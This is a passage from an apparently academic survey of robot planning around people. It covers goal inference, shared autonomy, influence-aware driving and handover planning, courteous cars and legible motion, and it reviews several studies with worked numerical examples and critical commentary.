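In *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the robot follows a group already walking in a suitable direction. A learned policy picks a point to follow, and a short-horizon planner steers safely towards it. In tests with recorded and simulated pedestrians, the robot froze less often and moved more safely and efficiently than with the reactive and learned methods used for comparison. But recorded pedestrians cannot step aside, so replays put any robot that counts on cooperation at a disadvantage. The cafeteria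 trial remains the better evidence on whether real people make room. Some people make more room than others, so the robot in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) estimates how cooperative the surrounding pedestrians are and adjusts how far ahead it plans.

### Planning as if the person shared the objective

Pedestrians and a robot only need to avoid one another. When a person and a robot work on the same task, the robot can make a stronger assumption, that the person is maximising the very reward it is maximising itself. Dragan calls this the perfect collaboration model. The robot plans for both of them at once:

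(u_R, u_H) = the pair of action sequences that maximises R_R(x⁰, u_R, u_H)

The robot treats the person's arms as if they were extra joints of its own. This is much easier than solving the interaction as a game, but the person soon departs from the plan. They may want something slightly different, not know what the robot is trying to do, or miss the best plan. The robot then computes a new joint plan, starting from wherever the person's action has left them both.

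The study by Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured how much this helps. Participants moved a cartoon figure around a screen alongside a robot figure. Each layout had five or six tasks scattered over a plane. Either partner could complete some of the tasks alone by reaching them, while others needed both partners at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. The two moved at the same speed and could not talk, and the aim was to finish everything as quickly as possible. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of places, with two travellers. Everyone worked with three robots:

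- The fixed robot computed the best joint plan at the start and kept to its half, unless the plan became impossible.
- The reactive robot computed a new joint plan each time the person reached a task.
- The predictive robot computed a new plan while the person was still on the way, using an estimate of where they were going.

For half of the participants, the predictive robot received the person's choice as soon as they clicked on a task, which the researchers called the oracle version. For the other half, the robot had to infer the choice from the figure's movement. The software moved the figure along a curve that at first veered to one side, so that the inference would sometimes fail. Its inference was wrong 27% of the time.

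The researchers recruited 234 people online. They excluded 32 who failed attention checks and 6 because of an experimental error, which left 196. Each person played the same 15 layouts once with each robot, for a total of 45 rounds.

| Comparison | Time saved per round (standard error) | In standard deviations | Extra tasks the robot did, out of 39 | Higher rating, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
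| Reactive over fixed | 0.52 s (0.03) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Predictive with inference over reactive | 0.47 s (0.04) | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.91 |
| Oracle over reactive | 0.69 s (0.04) | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.44 |

The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, so those in the table are calculated from its standard errors. These imply that the time difference between two robots varied across participants with a standard deviation of about 0.4 seconds. Effects above 1 count as very large, but each participant's figure is an average over 15 rounds, which removes much of the noise. A half-second difference would be harder to notice in a single round.

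Participants still noticed the differences. They preferred the predictive robot to the reactive one and the reactive one to the fixed one, and they favoured the predictive robot more as they played. One likely reason is that it got in their way less. The person and the fixed robot went for the same single-partner task 18% of the time, compared with 9% for the predictive robot and 1.5% for the oracle.

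Unexpectedly, the robot that sometimes guessed wrong completed 1.7 more tasks than the oracle. The researchers suspect that wrong guesses led it to do other tasks. Its teams still took 0.34 seconds longer per round than the oracle's, so the number of tasks a robot completes is a poor measure of how much it helps.

All three robots assumed that the person would follow the best joint plan from then on, which is unrealistic. The assumption did little harm to the two adaptive robots because they relied on it only until their next update. Each new plan also started from the person's current situation, so the person could still make the best choice from there even if they had departed from the previous plan.

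The study's conditions differed from those in a real kitchen or workshop. Participants chose tasks but did not control how their figure moved, and the researchers chose layouts where simulations predicted clear differences between the reactive and predictive robots. Liu and colleagues add that adapting may not help everywhere. Earlier research found that when a manufacturing schedule is fixed in advance, people prefer the robot to lead and give instructions.

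### Reading a goal from half a movement

The predictive robot's advantage came from acting before the person arrived. Bayes' rule for a Boltzmann-rational person, from the first section, already gives a belief after each action. For a hand in continuous motion, the robot needs the probability of the half of the path it has seen. Let V_g(x) be the lowest cost of getting from position x to goal g. With cost as negative reward and β = 1, multiplying the probabilities of all the small movements gives approximately

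P(path so far | g) = exp(V_g(start) − cost so far − V_g(now))

When the cost is just distance, the cost so far is the same for every goal and cancels, leaving V_g(start) − V_g(now), the progress the hand has made towards each goal.

Suppose a person's hand starts 50 centimetres from both the cup and the plate, and every 10 centimetres of movement costs 1. After moving 23 centimetres, the hand is 30 centimetres from the cup and 40 from the plate. The remaining cost has fallen by 2 for the cup and 1 for the plate. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the probability that the person is reaching for the cup rises to e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 before the hand has covered half the distance to it.

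When a robot helps with a person's movement, it can wrongly count its own contribution as evidence of the person's goal. For example, when someone steers a robot arm with a joystick, the arm may help by moving towards a cup that seems to be the likely goal. If the robot then counts that motion as evidence, the probability it assigns to the cup will keep rising. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) avoids this loop by computing the probability of each goal only from the person's inputs.

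### Acting before the goal is certain

Is 0.73 enough to act on? That depends on what the robot could gain or lose. Suppose it could fetch a saucer, which saves the person 10 seconds if they want the cup and costs them 20 if they don't, because the saucer is in the way. With b as the belief in the cup,

expected saving = 10b − 20(1 − b) = 30b − 20

This is positive when b is above two thirds. At 0.73 the robot should fetch the saucer, for an average saving of 1.9 seconds. A robot that always acted on the most likely goal would fetch it even at 0.51 and lose 4.7 seconds on average.

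One action may also help with either goal. If opening a cupboard saves 4 seconds whichever object the person wants, the robot should open it when the probability that the person wants the saucer is 0.73. Fetching the saucer is better only when that probability is above 0.8.

Javdani and colleagues applied this reasoning to *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a robot jointly control one machine. The usual approach was to predict the likeliest goal and blend the person's command with an automatic movement towards it, adding more of the automatic movement as confidence rose. Javdani's robot instead considers all the goals at once:

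Q(b, a, u) = the sum over goals g of b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u)

Q is a cost, so lower is better. Q_g is the cost of taking action a now, given the person's input u, and then moving optimally toward g. It includes a penalty for departing from what the person commanded. If three objects are ahead of the arm, moving forward lowers the cost for each of them, so the arm can help without identifying which one the person wants.

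The method is called hindsight optimisation because it estimates cost as if the robot will learn the goal right after the present step. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), a longer account, points out that this is the best case, so the estimated cost can never exceed the true one. The assumption also means that the robot never acts just to find out the goal. Javdani and colleagues accept this because a person at a joystick constantly supplies new evidence anyway, and constant questions would be annoying.

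The researchers compared hindsight optimisation with blending in a study of ten people, all with experience in robotics. Each person used two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a glass, once with each system. With hindsight optimisation, people finished faster (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they did not like it better. On a scale from 1 (preferred blending) to 7 (preferred hindsight optimisation), with 4 meaning no preference, the average was 2.9. With so few people, this was not statistically significant, but it surprised the researchers because people in earlier studies had been happy to give up some control for speed.

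The recorded movements suggest why opinions differed. Some of those who liked the new method had changed how they steered, letting the arm do most of the moving and giving only small corrections. Those who preferred blending were often pushing against the arm, and one participant disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own. The blending system began helping only when the arm came near an object, so the timing of the help may explain some of the difference in speed and comfort. On this evidence, the expected-cost rule saves time, but participants also wanted other things, and the penalty for departing from their commands was too weak or of the wrong kind to capture them.

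Javdani's model also assumes that people steer as if the robot were not helping, which was not true of the participants who changed their steering. Dropping this assumption creates a circular problem, because how a person acts depends on the robot's policy, which in turn depends on how the person acts. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by first computing what the person would do if they could also control the robot. The method then extracts a policy for the person alone, adds some randomness, and repeats the process for each objective the person might have. The robot plans for the whole set of possible people.

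In their test, a person and a robot repaired two devices together on a grid of 12 squares, and the robot did not know which device the person wanted to repair first. Even this small problem has 2,304 states. The robot could complete the job when the model of the person had up to 100 internal states. With only 50, the model of someone who preferred the left-hand device covered only 13 of the 15 steps the job took.

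### Goals that nobody listed in advance

Every method so far chooses among goals that a designer has listed. In a kitchen, the same ingredients can go into too many dishes to list, and people often describe what they want loosely. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a system that combines what a person says with what they do.

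Suppose someone asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and fetches oats and fruit. A language model proposes goals that fit both the words and the actions, such as fruit oatmeal or a fruit parfait, and scores each one. It also scores how relevant each possible next action is to each goal and to each stated preference. The robot adds up these scores with adjustable weights, searches a few steps ahead through alternating human and robot actions, and takes the first action of the best sequence. This method again helps with several goals at once, using relevance scores instead of costs.

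BALI can also ask a question. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of its belief,

H = −(the sum over goals g of p(g) × log p(g))

which is 0 when one goal is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n goals are equally likely. The robot asks when H / log n exceeds the current cost of interrupting. That cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. With two goals at 0.88 and 0.12, the ratio is 0.53, so the robot would ask if the cost had fallen below that. It picks the question whose answers should reduce the entropy most. "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" is a good one here because it separates oatmeal from parfait.

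The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions covering 30 recipes, which took 22.7 steps on average. Each simulated person had two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and made no mistakes, so the robot caused any extra steps. The robot did not have the list of recipes.

| Method | Extra steps | Steps at which its top guess was right |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56% |
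| Large language model alone | 11.4 | 45% |
| Actions alone | 11.8 | 50% |
| GOOD, an earlier method that uses dialogue | 13.4 | 57% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 79% |

Without asking questions, BALI named the right dish barely more often than GOOD did, but it wasted far fewer steps. The right dish was among BALI's top three guesses 98% of the time, and many actions are useful for several similar dishes, so a robot can help without knowing exactly which dish the person has in mind. Asking questions, about two per session, did the most to improve how often BALI named the right dish.

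The paper reports that BALI's last wrong guess came only 6% to 7% of the way through a session, and that BALI was right at 75% to 79% of steps. These figures are inconsistent, because a robot that made no wrong guesses after the first 7% of a session would have been right at more than 90% of steps.

Language also helps less when the robot knows the 30 recipes. In that setting, an earlier method that used only actions caused 2.1 extra steps, compared with 1.9 for BALI without questions or stored recipe steps. Language seems to help most when the robot has no list of recipes to choose from.

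There is little evidence from real people. Three members of the research group who had not worked on the project each cooked a pretend meal with a robot arm, saying each action aloud so the robot did not have to recognise it. In one session the arm started blending when it should have kept fetching ingredients, and in another it poured oil into a bowl where the cook didn't want it. The arm used a small language model from 2025 and took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step.

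### When the person changes their mind

BALI's tests also assumed that the person's goal stays the same. But a cook may start a salad, notice the chocolate and make a dessert instead. Ordinary Bayesian updating adjusts slowly to such a change. In the example from the first section, two moves to the left raised the robot's belief that the person wanted the cup to 0.98. If the person now decides on the plate and moves right, that belief falls only to 0.88, because the two earlier moves still count in full.

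The standard correction assumes that the goal may change at any step. Before each update, the robot shifts some probability from each goal to the others. If it assumes a 10% chance of a switch, the belief of 0.98 drops to 0.88 before the update and to 0.51 after the move to the right. The robot reacts much faster because it gives less weight to earlier observations, but it keeps no record of which earlier steps still matter. For example, the fruit someone chopped for a smoothie may be just as useful if they switch to making a parfait.

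*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has a list of recipes and many possible orders of steps for each. The robot tracks several subsets of the person's past actions that might belong to the current recipe. It assumes that the goal is unchanged until a new action leaves no subset that fits any recipe, and then it concludes that the person has switched goals.

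The robot then decides which past actions to keep. Actions that appear in many recipes, such as fetching yoghurt, are most likely to remain useful, so it drops the most specialised ones first until the remaining actions and the new one all fit a single recipe. It keeps up to three such versions of the past, plans three steps ahead from each, and chooses the action that scores best across all of them. It also favours actions that leave the person to take the step that reveals their goal.

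The researchers simulated all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, with a cook who began one and switched to the other at a random point. One version of the cook acted perfectly and another made a mistake at 10% of steps. For both versions, the new method found the cook's second goal sooner and wasted fewer steps than the standard correction. With a third version, who never switched, the two methods settled on the right recipe at about the same time, roughly halfway through. The paper shows the sizes of these differences only in a chart.

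It also describes one demonstration on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The cook started a berry smoothie but then put yoghurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method detected the switch to a parfait and brought oatmeal, while the standard correction did not catch up until the final step.

The recipe list limits how well a robot can detect that a cook has switched dishes. The robot can't detect a switch while the two dishes share the same steps, and it can mistake an error, or a dish that isn't on the list, for a change of mind. BALI can propose unlisted dishes, but Ghose and colleagues have tested it only on cooks who stick to their plan.

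## Planning on how people will react

Most of the robots in the previous section predicted what a person would do and fitted their plans around it. People also fit their plans around the robot. A driver brakes when a car pulls in ahead, and someone taking a mug from a robot arm grips whichever part is easiest to reach. A planner that can compute these reactions can choose actions that lead to the reaction that best serves the robot's objective. This keeps a car from freezing in heavy traffic, but it also lets the car force other people to give way.

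### One optimisation inside another

The best-response formula from the first section puts one optimisation inside another, because the robot searches over its own plans and has to work out how the person would respond to each. With two options on each side, as in the merge table, a computer can try every combination. But steering and acceleration are continuous, so a car needs a quicker way to find which small change to its plan would help most.

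Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, give the calculation. A change in the car's plan affects its reward directly and also through the person's reaction:

slope of the car's reward = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (du_H*/du_R)

Here u_H* is the person's best response. The last factor, which measures how much the response shifts when the plan shifts, looks hard to compute because u_H* is itself the result of a search. But at the best response, the slope of the person's reward with respect to their own action is zero, and it must stay zero when the car's plan changes slightly. Differentiating that condition gives

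du_H*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R) / (∂²R_H/∂u_H²)

For whole sequences of actions these terms are matrices, and the division becomes a matrix inverse.

Suppose a car edges n units towards the next lane and the driver there slows by s units. The driver's reward is R_H = −s² − (n − s)², where the first term penalises lost speed and the second penalises the discomfort of slowing too little or too much for the intrusion. The mixed second derivative of R_H is 2 and the second derivative in s is −4, so the driver maximises R_H by slowing half a unit for every unit the car moves over. If the car gains 4 for each unit the driver slows and loses n² for leaving the centre of its lane, its reward is 2n − n², which is highest at n = 1. A car that took the driver's speed as fixed would count only the n² penalty and stay where it was.

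Gradient-based optimisation finds only the best plan near its starting point, so a car that starts with a plan to merge behind someone may never find the plan to merge ahead.

### Handing over a mug

The person's reply does not have to be far-sighted. Dragan describes a handover task in which participants took an object from a robot and put it down in a set place. The robot and the person shared one objective, which was to keep the strain on the person's arm low. The robot's human model was *myopic*: it assumed that people choose the grip that is most comfortable now, even if it will be awkward a moment later. In symbols, the person's action at time t is

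u_Hᵗ(u_Rᵗ) = the u_H that maximises r_R(xᵗ, u_Rᵗ, u_H)

The formula uses the reward for a single step. The robot then chooses how to hold the object so that the person's short-sighted response gives the highest total reward over the handover and the placement.

Suppose the object is a mug that belongs on a shelf, with these made-up amounts of strain:

| How the robot holds the mug | Person's grip | Strain at the handover | Strain at the shelf | Total |
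|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle towards the person | Handle | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Handle towards the person | Rim | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Handle turned away | Handle | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Handle turned away | Rim | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Someone who looked ahead would take the rim whichever way the robot held the mug. A robot that expected this would have no reason to prefer either position, and might well offer the handle. A short-sighted person would then take the handle and have to twist an arm or change grip at the shelf. If the robot turns the handle away, the same person takes the rim, and the total strain falls from 7 to 3.

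The study's model assigned a probability to each grip, and the robot minimised the expected strain. The robot led people to use better grips, both in simulation and with real participants. It did so by making the tempting grip less comfortable, which is easy to defend as long as the robot is right about where the mug is going and what strains that person's arm.

People's arms differ, so the second condition needs data. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues have the robot estimate each person's comfort during use. It offers objects in different positions and watches how the person takes them, so every handover also gives it data about that person's comfort.

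### Merging ahead of another driver

On a road, the robot and the person no longer share an objective. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated car a model of the other driver's reward. The car planned its actions by assuming the driver would respond in the way that maximised that reward. They learned this model by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function under which recorded behaviour is nearly optimal.

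A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares two cars making the same lane change. One treats the human driver in the other lane as a moving obstacle, so it plans cautiously and merges behind. The other takes the driver's reaction into account and merges ahead, because it predicts that the driver will brake. With other goals, the same method produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and at an intersection it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first.

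In a driving simulator, people reacted much as the car had planned. Dragan reports that the car earned significantly more reward than one that treated drivers as obstacles. That reward was the car's own, so the result does not show how the manoeuvres affected the people who braked.

To see how much the car risks, suppose a crash is worse than in the first section's merging example. Merging is now worth 3 if the driver in the next lane brakes and −100 if not, and waiting is worth 0. As before, a car that assumes the driver will keep a constant speed waits, and a car that expects the driver to make a best response merges.

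Now let q be the probability that the driver is inattentive and will not brake. Merging is then worth

3(1 − q) − 100q = 3 − 103q

which is positive only if q is below 3/103, or about 2.9%. A crash costing 100 is still mild by the standards of the second section. At 10,000, the limit falls to 0.03%.

### Nudging to find out who is driving

A human driver in this position often edges over a little and watches what happens. Suppose 10% of drivers are inattentive. Merging outright is worth 3 − 10.3 = −7.3, so the car should not do it. But suppose it can first nudge towards the line, for a penalty of 0.5. An attentive driver eases off 95% of the time, and an inattentive one happens to do so 5% of the time.

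If the driver eases off, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of inattention from 10% to 0.6%, and the car can merge. If the driver does not, the probability rises to 68%, and the car drops back. This plan has an expected value of about 1.6 after subtracting the penalty for the nudge, compared with 0 for waiting.

A planner that considered every belief it might come to hold would discover such nudges by itself. That problem, a partially observable Markov decision process, is too hard to solve exactly for continuous driving. Sadigh and colleagues therefore reward the car directly for becoming less uncertain. With b as its belief about the driver's type and H as the entropy introduced in the previous section, the reward at each step is

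H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ × (reward for driving well)

The first two terms are the *information gain*. The car computes how each type of driver would respond to a plan and how much each response would change its belief, then averages the results. The weight λ, set by trial and error, keeps the car from colliding with people to learn about them.

In the example, the nudge reduces the entropy from 0.47 bits to an average of 0.17, an information gain of 0.30 bits. Driving straight on gains no information if both types of driver would carry on as before. A single observation can also increase the entropy. If the driver doesn't ease off, it rises to 0.91 bits, because the car had been fairly confident that the driver was attentive.

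Information gain is only a stand-in for usefulness. If half of all drivers were inattentive, the same nudge would yield 0.71 bits, more than twice as much. But a driver who eased off would still have a 5% chance of being inattentive, which is above the 2.9% limit, so the car would wait after one nudge however the driver responded. The bonus is therefore highest in the case where the information doesn't affect the car's decision. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the driver's state is not the end goal and that balancing it against the task remains a challenge.

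They tested the method with eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. Each person drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a phone in others. The car either probed or only observed. It probed in three ways:

- On a motorway, it nudged into the person's lane.
- When the person was behind it, it braked slightly.
- At an intersection, it inched forward.

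When the car probed, attentive drivers kept a larger distance or slowed down. When it only observed, attentive and distracted drivers behaved much more alike. For both, the probing car assigned a higher probability to the driver's correct state than the observing car did, and it changed its behaviour as it learned. With a distracted driver, it returned to its lane, braked less, or stopped at the intersection and backed up to make room.

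The differences between all four conditions were significant at p < 0.0001. With eight people, the p-value is probably this small largely because the analysis counted many moments from each drive, which are far from independent. Averaged over both cars, the probability assigned to "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These averages include the start of each drive, when the car had few observations, but a remaining doubt of 0.34 is more than ten times the limit in the merge example.

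The model of distraction was also crude. The researchers modelled a distracted driver by taking the reward function learned from ordinary driving and reducing the weight on avoiding collisions. The modelled driver therefore watches the road but cares less about crashing, while someone playing a phone game cares just as much but hasn't seen the other car.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) later combined the two methods and reported that probing also made the car more efficient, which the first study had not measured. Neither result shows that people will tolerate being probed. The 2016 paper warns that they may react badly, and that probing may make a defensive driver more aggressive.

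### Getting a cook to reveal the recipe

A nudge on the road barely interferes with the task, but when a robot and a person are making something together, a badly chosen probe can spoil the work. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (September 2026), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues proposed that the robot steer towards *critical decision points*, situations in which people with different goals would do different things next.

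To find them, the robot takes each possible goal g and predicts the probabilities π_g of the person's next actions. It then adds up the differences between every pair of goals:

M(state) = the sum over pairs of goals of D(π_g, π_g′)

D is any symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose a cook holding kale puts it in the bowl with probability 0.9 when making salad and 0.1 when making stew, and otherwise puts it in the pan. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, is 0.8, so the robot will learn a lot about which dish the cook is making by watching the next move. If the cook would fetch a tomato next for either dish, the distance is 0 and the robot learns nothing about the dish by watching.

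The robot looks four moves ahead, alternating its own actions with the person's likely ones. It favours actions that fit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon or collecting water, and actions that lead the person to a choice that reveals which recipe they are making. These aims support each other because when the robot does the general steps, it leaves the person with the specific, more revealing ones. The general steps also do little harm if the robot has guessed the wrong recipe.

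In simulation, the robot had to work out which of 30 recipes the cook was making. The correct sequence took 18.7 steps on average. The researchers compared their method with three others: the 2016 information-gain method adapted to cooking, an earlier version of their method that ignored past actions, and Bayesian Delegation, which infers who is doing which task and acts on the likeliest goal. They also ran each method once on two recipes with a physical robot arm.

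| Method | Extra steps, simulation | Extra steps, smoothie with robot arm | Extra steps, parfait with robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The information-gain robot did badly because it fetched highly specific items early, such as an onion for what turned out to be a smoothie. With parts of the new method removed, a robot that only chose general actions identified the recipe well but wasted steps, while one that only tried to change its belief wasted fewer steps but identified the recipe poorly.

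The simulated cook never made mistakes or changed goals, and one of the researchers played the cook in both trials with the arm. The rules also helped, because the partners took strict turns and could neither pass nor repeat a completed step. Once the robot had fetched the spoon and the water, the cook had little choice but to do something revealing. In a real kitchen, the cook could wait, wipe the counter or ask what the robot was doing. The large gap of 0.70 against 7.02 steps therefore supports the planning idea under these rules, but it is little evidence yet of how easily real cooks can be steered.

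Ghose and colleagues also tested the idea on an opponent, in a game of hide-and-seek. The robot showed itself briefly to drive the hider towards a place where the possible hiding routes diverged, then moved out of sight and watched which route the hider took. With a researcher steering the hider along set routes, the robot caught it in 27 time steps on average. A robot that searched at random took 39 steps longer, and one that chased the hider on sight took 24 steps longer. The chasing robot kept coming into view, which triggered evasive moves that hid the plan it was trying to infer.

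### Drivers learn the car's habits

All of these planners assume that a person reacts to the same action in the same way every time. But a driver who has braked for an aggressive car ten times may have learned by the eleventh that the car will back off if the driver doesn't brake.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a best-response car on a simulated motorway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Some of the results first appeared in a 2023 conference paper. Each participant met the car 12 times in each setting. The car's reward was the negative of the other driver's speed, minus 10 for a collision, so it was rewarded only for slowing people down. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

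In the online study, 45 people watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. On the motorway and at the intersection, they passed significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first. At the roundabout the change was not significant (p = 0.25), apparently because people seldom yielded there to begin with. The researchers suggest that the participants already thought they had the right of way.

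In the in-person study, ten people drove with a wheel and pedals. Before encountering the car, they practised until they reached expert scores, so that later improvement would not simply reflect better driving. In all three settings, they still travelled significantly further in their last encounter than in their first. The reported test statistics imply increases of about 0.8 standard deviations on the motorway, 1.0 at the intersection and 1.8 at the roundabout. These drivers had learned to anticipate and avoid the car, whereas online participants had learned to ignore it.

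The samples are small, and each comparison uses only one first encounter and one last encounter. The car also had no destination and was there only to get in the way, which gave people a strong reason to resist it. A car that needs a gap to reach its exit might keep its influence for longer. Still, the same change appeared in both choices and actual driving, and a model whose predictions stay the same over repeated encounters cannot account for it.

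Sagheb and colleagues respond with a model in which the driver's habits can change. The driver's action depends on a current strategy z, such as driving defensively. The strategy changes after each encounter according to a rule φ, and φ can itself change with experience:

action = π(state, z)

next z = g_s(state, both actions, z, φ)

next φ = g_l(state, both actions, φ)

The robot doesn't observe z or φ, so it keeps a belief about both. It chooses actions for their effect on later encounters as well as the present one. In a study with 20 drivers and 30 encounters per setting with each type of car, this planner held drivers back more than the best-response car did, both on the motorway and at the intersection. It also did better than a best-response car with random noise added to its movements. At the intersection it had fewer collisions than either, but on the motorway it had about as many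 as the noisy car.

The car succeeded partly because it was hard to predict. Participants rated it less predictable than the other two cars and felt they had to change their own driving more.

A simpler version for a drone added an explicit bonus for the person's uncertainty about the drone's reward, measured as the entropy of the person's belief. Sadigh's car, by contrast, was rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver. In the drone experiment, eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while the drone kept crossing their path. The drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. It spent significantly less time backing up than a best-response drone, which means that people yielded to it more often.

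This works as engineering, but people walking through a room with a drone would presumably like to know when it will stop. Under the paper's definition, a robot influences a person if the person's behaviour changes and the robot's reward goes up, regardless of the person's own reward. A robot that changes what people want, and not just what they do, raises a further problem, which belongs in the discussion of assistance.

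### Whose costs count

Better planning makes this gap more serious. A car with a poor model of other drivers stays out of their way, even if its objective gives them no weight, because its planner cannot find a better option. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) observe in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that as planners improve, cars go from too timid to too aggressive, and the contents of the objective matter more.

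The second section added a share of the other driver's reward to the car's objective. That charges the car for everything that goes badly for the driver, including a lorry ahead that has nothing to do with the car. Sun and colleagues charge it only for what it makes worse. With costs in place of rewards, the car minimises

C_R = C_self + λ_c × C_court

C_court = max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_H is the cost to the other driver under the car's plan, C_alt is that driver's cost in some alternative situation, and λ_c is the weight on courtesy. The courtesy term penalises the car for raising the driver's cost above C_alt but does not reward it for lowering the cost below C_alt.

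Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. The theory supports giving gains less weight than losses, but giving them no weight goes further and means that a courteous car never tries to make anyone better off than they would be under the alternative.

In the merge example, suppose that braking leaves an attentive driver one unit worse off than driving on undisturbed. Merging is now worth 3 − λ_c to the car and waiting is worth 0. If the weight λ_c is above 3, the car waits even if it is certain that the driver will brake. The car would also be penalised for nudging to test a driver's attention whenever the nudge made an attentive person slow down, which the 2016 information-gathering objective did not account for.

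The result depends on the alternative, and Sun and colleagues consider three: the car might not have been there, it might have been there only to help the driver, or it might have carried on doing what it was already doing.

For a simple lane change, all three alternatives give the same answer, because in each the driver continues undisturbed. They differ when a driver wants to turn right onto a road and the car is approaching along it. Suppose the driver's cost is 0 when turning freely and 2 when slowing for the car. Under the first two alternatives, C_alt is 0, so keeping speed causes 2 units of inconvenience, and the car gives way if the weight on courtesy, λ_c, is large enough. Under the third, C_alt is already 2, so keeping speed adds no inconvenience and the car goes first however large λ_c is.

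The third alternative sounds fair to the car's passenger, who also needs to get somewhere. But the planner recalculates it at every step from the car's latest action. Once the car has begun to crowd someone, the planner would treat the crowding as normal, and the car could make that person yield through a series of small steps, each adding little inconvenience.

In simulations, the selfish car cut in with a small gap and made the driver brake. Raising the courtesy weight λ_c widened the gap until the driver could keep going at the same speed. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind. At an intersection, it waited for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left. The courtesy term therefore worked as its designers intended, but the simulated drivers all computed best responses, and real drivers might judge the gaps differently.

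Sun and colleagues fitted their model to NGSIM, a set of recorded trajectories of human drivers, and found that including courtesy brought the predicted paths significantly closer to the paths people actually drove. So people seem to put some weight on the inconvenience they cause. A designer could copy that weight from the recordings or set it higher. Sun and colleagues suggest setting it higher especially when the car has no passengers.

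Sagheb and colleagues point out that people may adapt to a car that always yields by driving aggressively around it. A high weight on courtesy, chosen for a single encounter, could therefore leave the car and its passenger worse off over many encounters.

Commercial operators have to settle on some balance. In December 2025, news reports described a shift in how Waymo's driverless taxis drove, towards a style that the company called "confidently assertive". Such a change in behaviour does not reveal the objective behind it. In the merge example, with λ_c as the weight on courtesy and q as the probability of inattention, merging is worth

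(1 − q)(3 − λ_c) − 100q

With λ_c = 2.5 and q = 1%, this comes to about −0.5, and the car waits. It would merge if its designers cut λ_c to 1 or reduced the crash penalty from 100 to 40, or if better sensing lowered q to 0.4%. The car would look the same to the driver in the next lane in all three cases, but only better sensing would make it better at telling who is going to brake.

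## Moving so that people can tell what the robot intends

Other drivers see only what the car has done so far and have to guess the rest, but the best-response planners in the previous section assume that drivers can see the car's plan. A driver who guesses wrong will react to a plan the car doesn't have. A robot whose planner tracks the person's belief about its intent, as the first section described, can choose movements that help the person guess correctly.

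### Predictable motion and legible motion

When people watch a partner move, they either predict the movement from a goal they know or infer the goal from the movement. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines a property of motion for each case. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the difference with handwriting. Friends who opened your diary would expect your usual scrawl, so it would be predictable even if it wasn't legible.

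Let C be the cost that the observer thinks the robot is keeping low, such as the length of its path. Then

predictable path to g = the path to g with the lowest C

For legibility, the robot needs a model of how the observer infers the goal. It can use the same formula with which a robot inferred a person's goal from half a hand movement, now with the person watching the robot:

P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(V_g(start) − C(path so far) − V_g(now))

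V_g(x) is again the lowest cost of getting from x to g, and P(g) is the probability the observer assigned to g before the movement began. A legible path leads the observer to assign a high probability to the true goal early in the movement.

These aims conflict, for example, when a robot reaches for one of two bottles 20 centimetres apart. Its hand starts 50 centimetres back from the midpoint between them. Its target is the right-hand bottle, and every 10 centimetres of movement carries a penalty of 1. The predictable path is a straight line. Halfway along it, the hand is 25.5 centimetres from the right bottle and 29.2 from the left, so an observer who initially thought both bottles equally likely gives the right one a probability of only 0.59.

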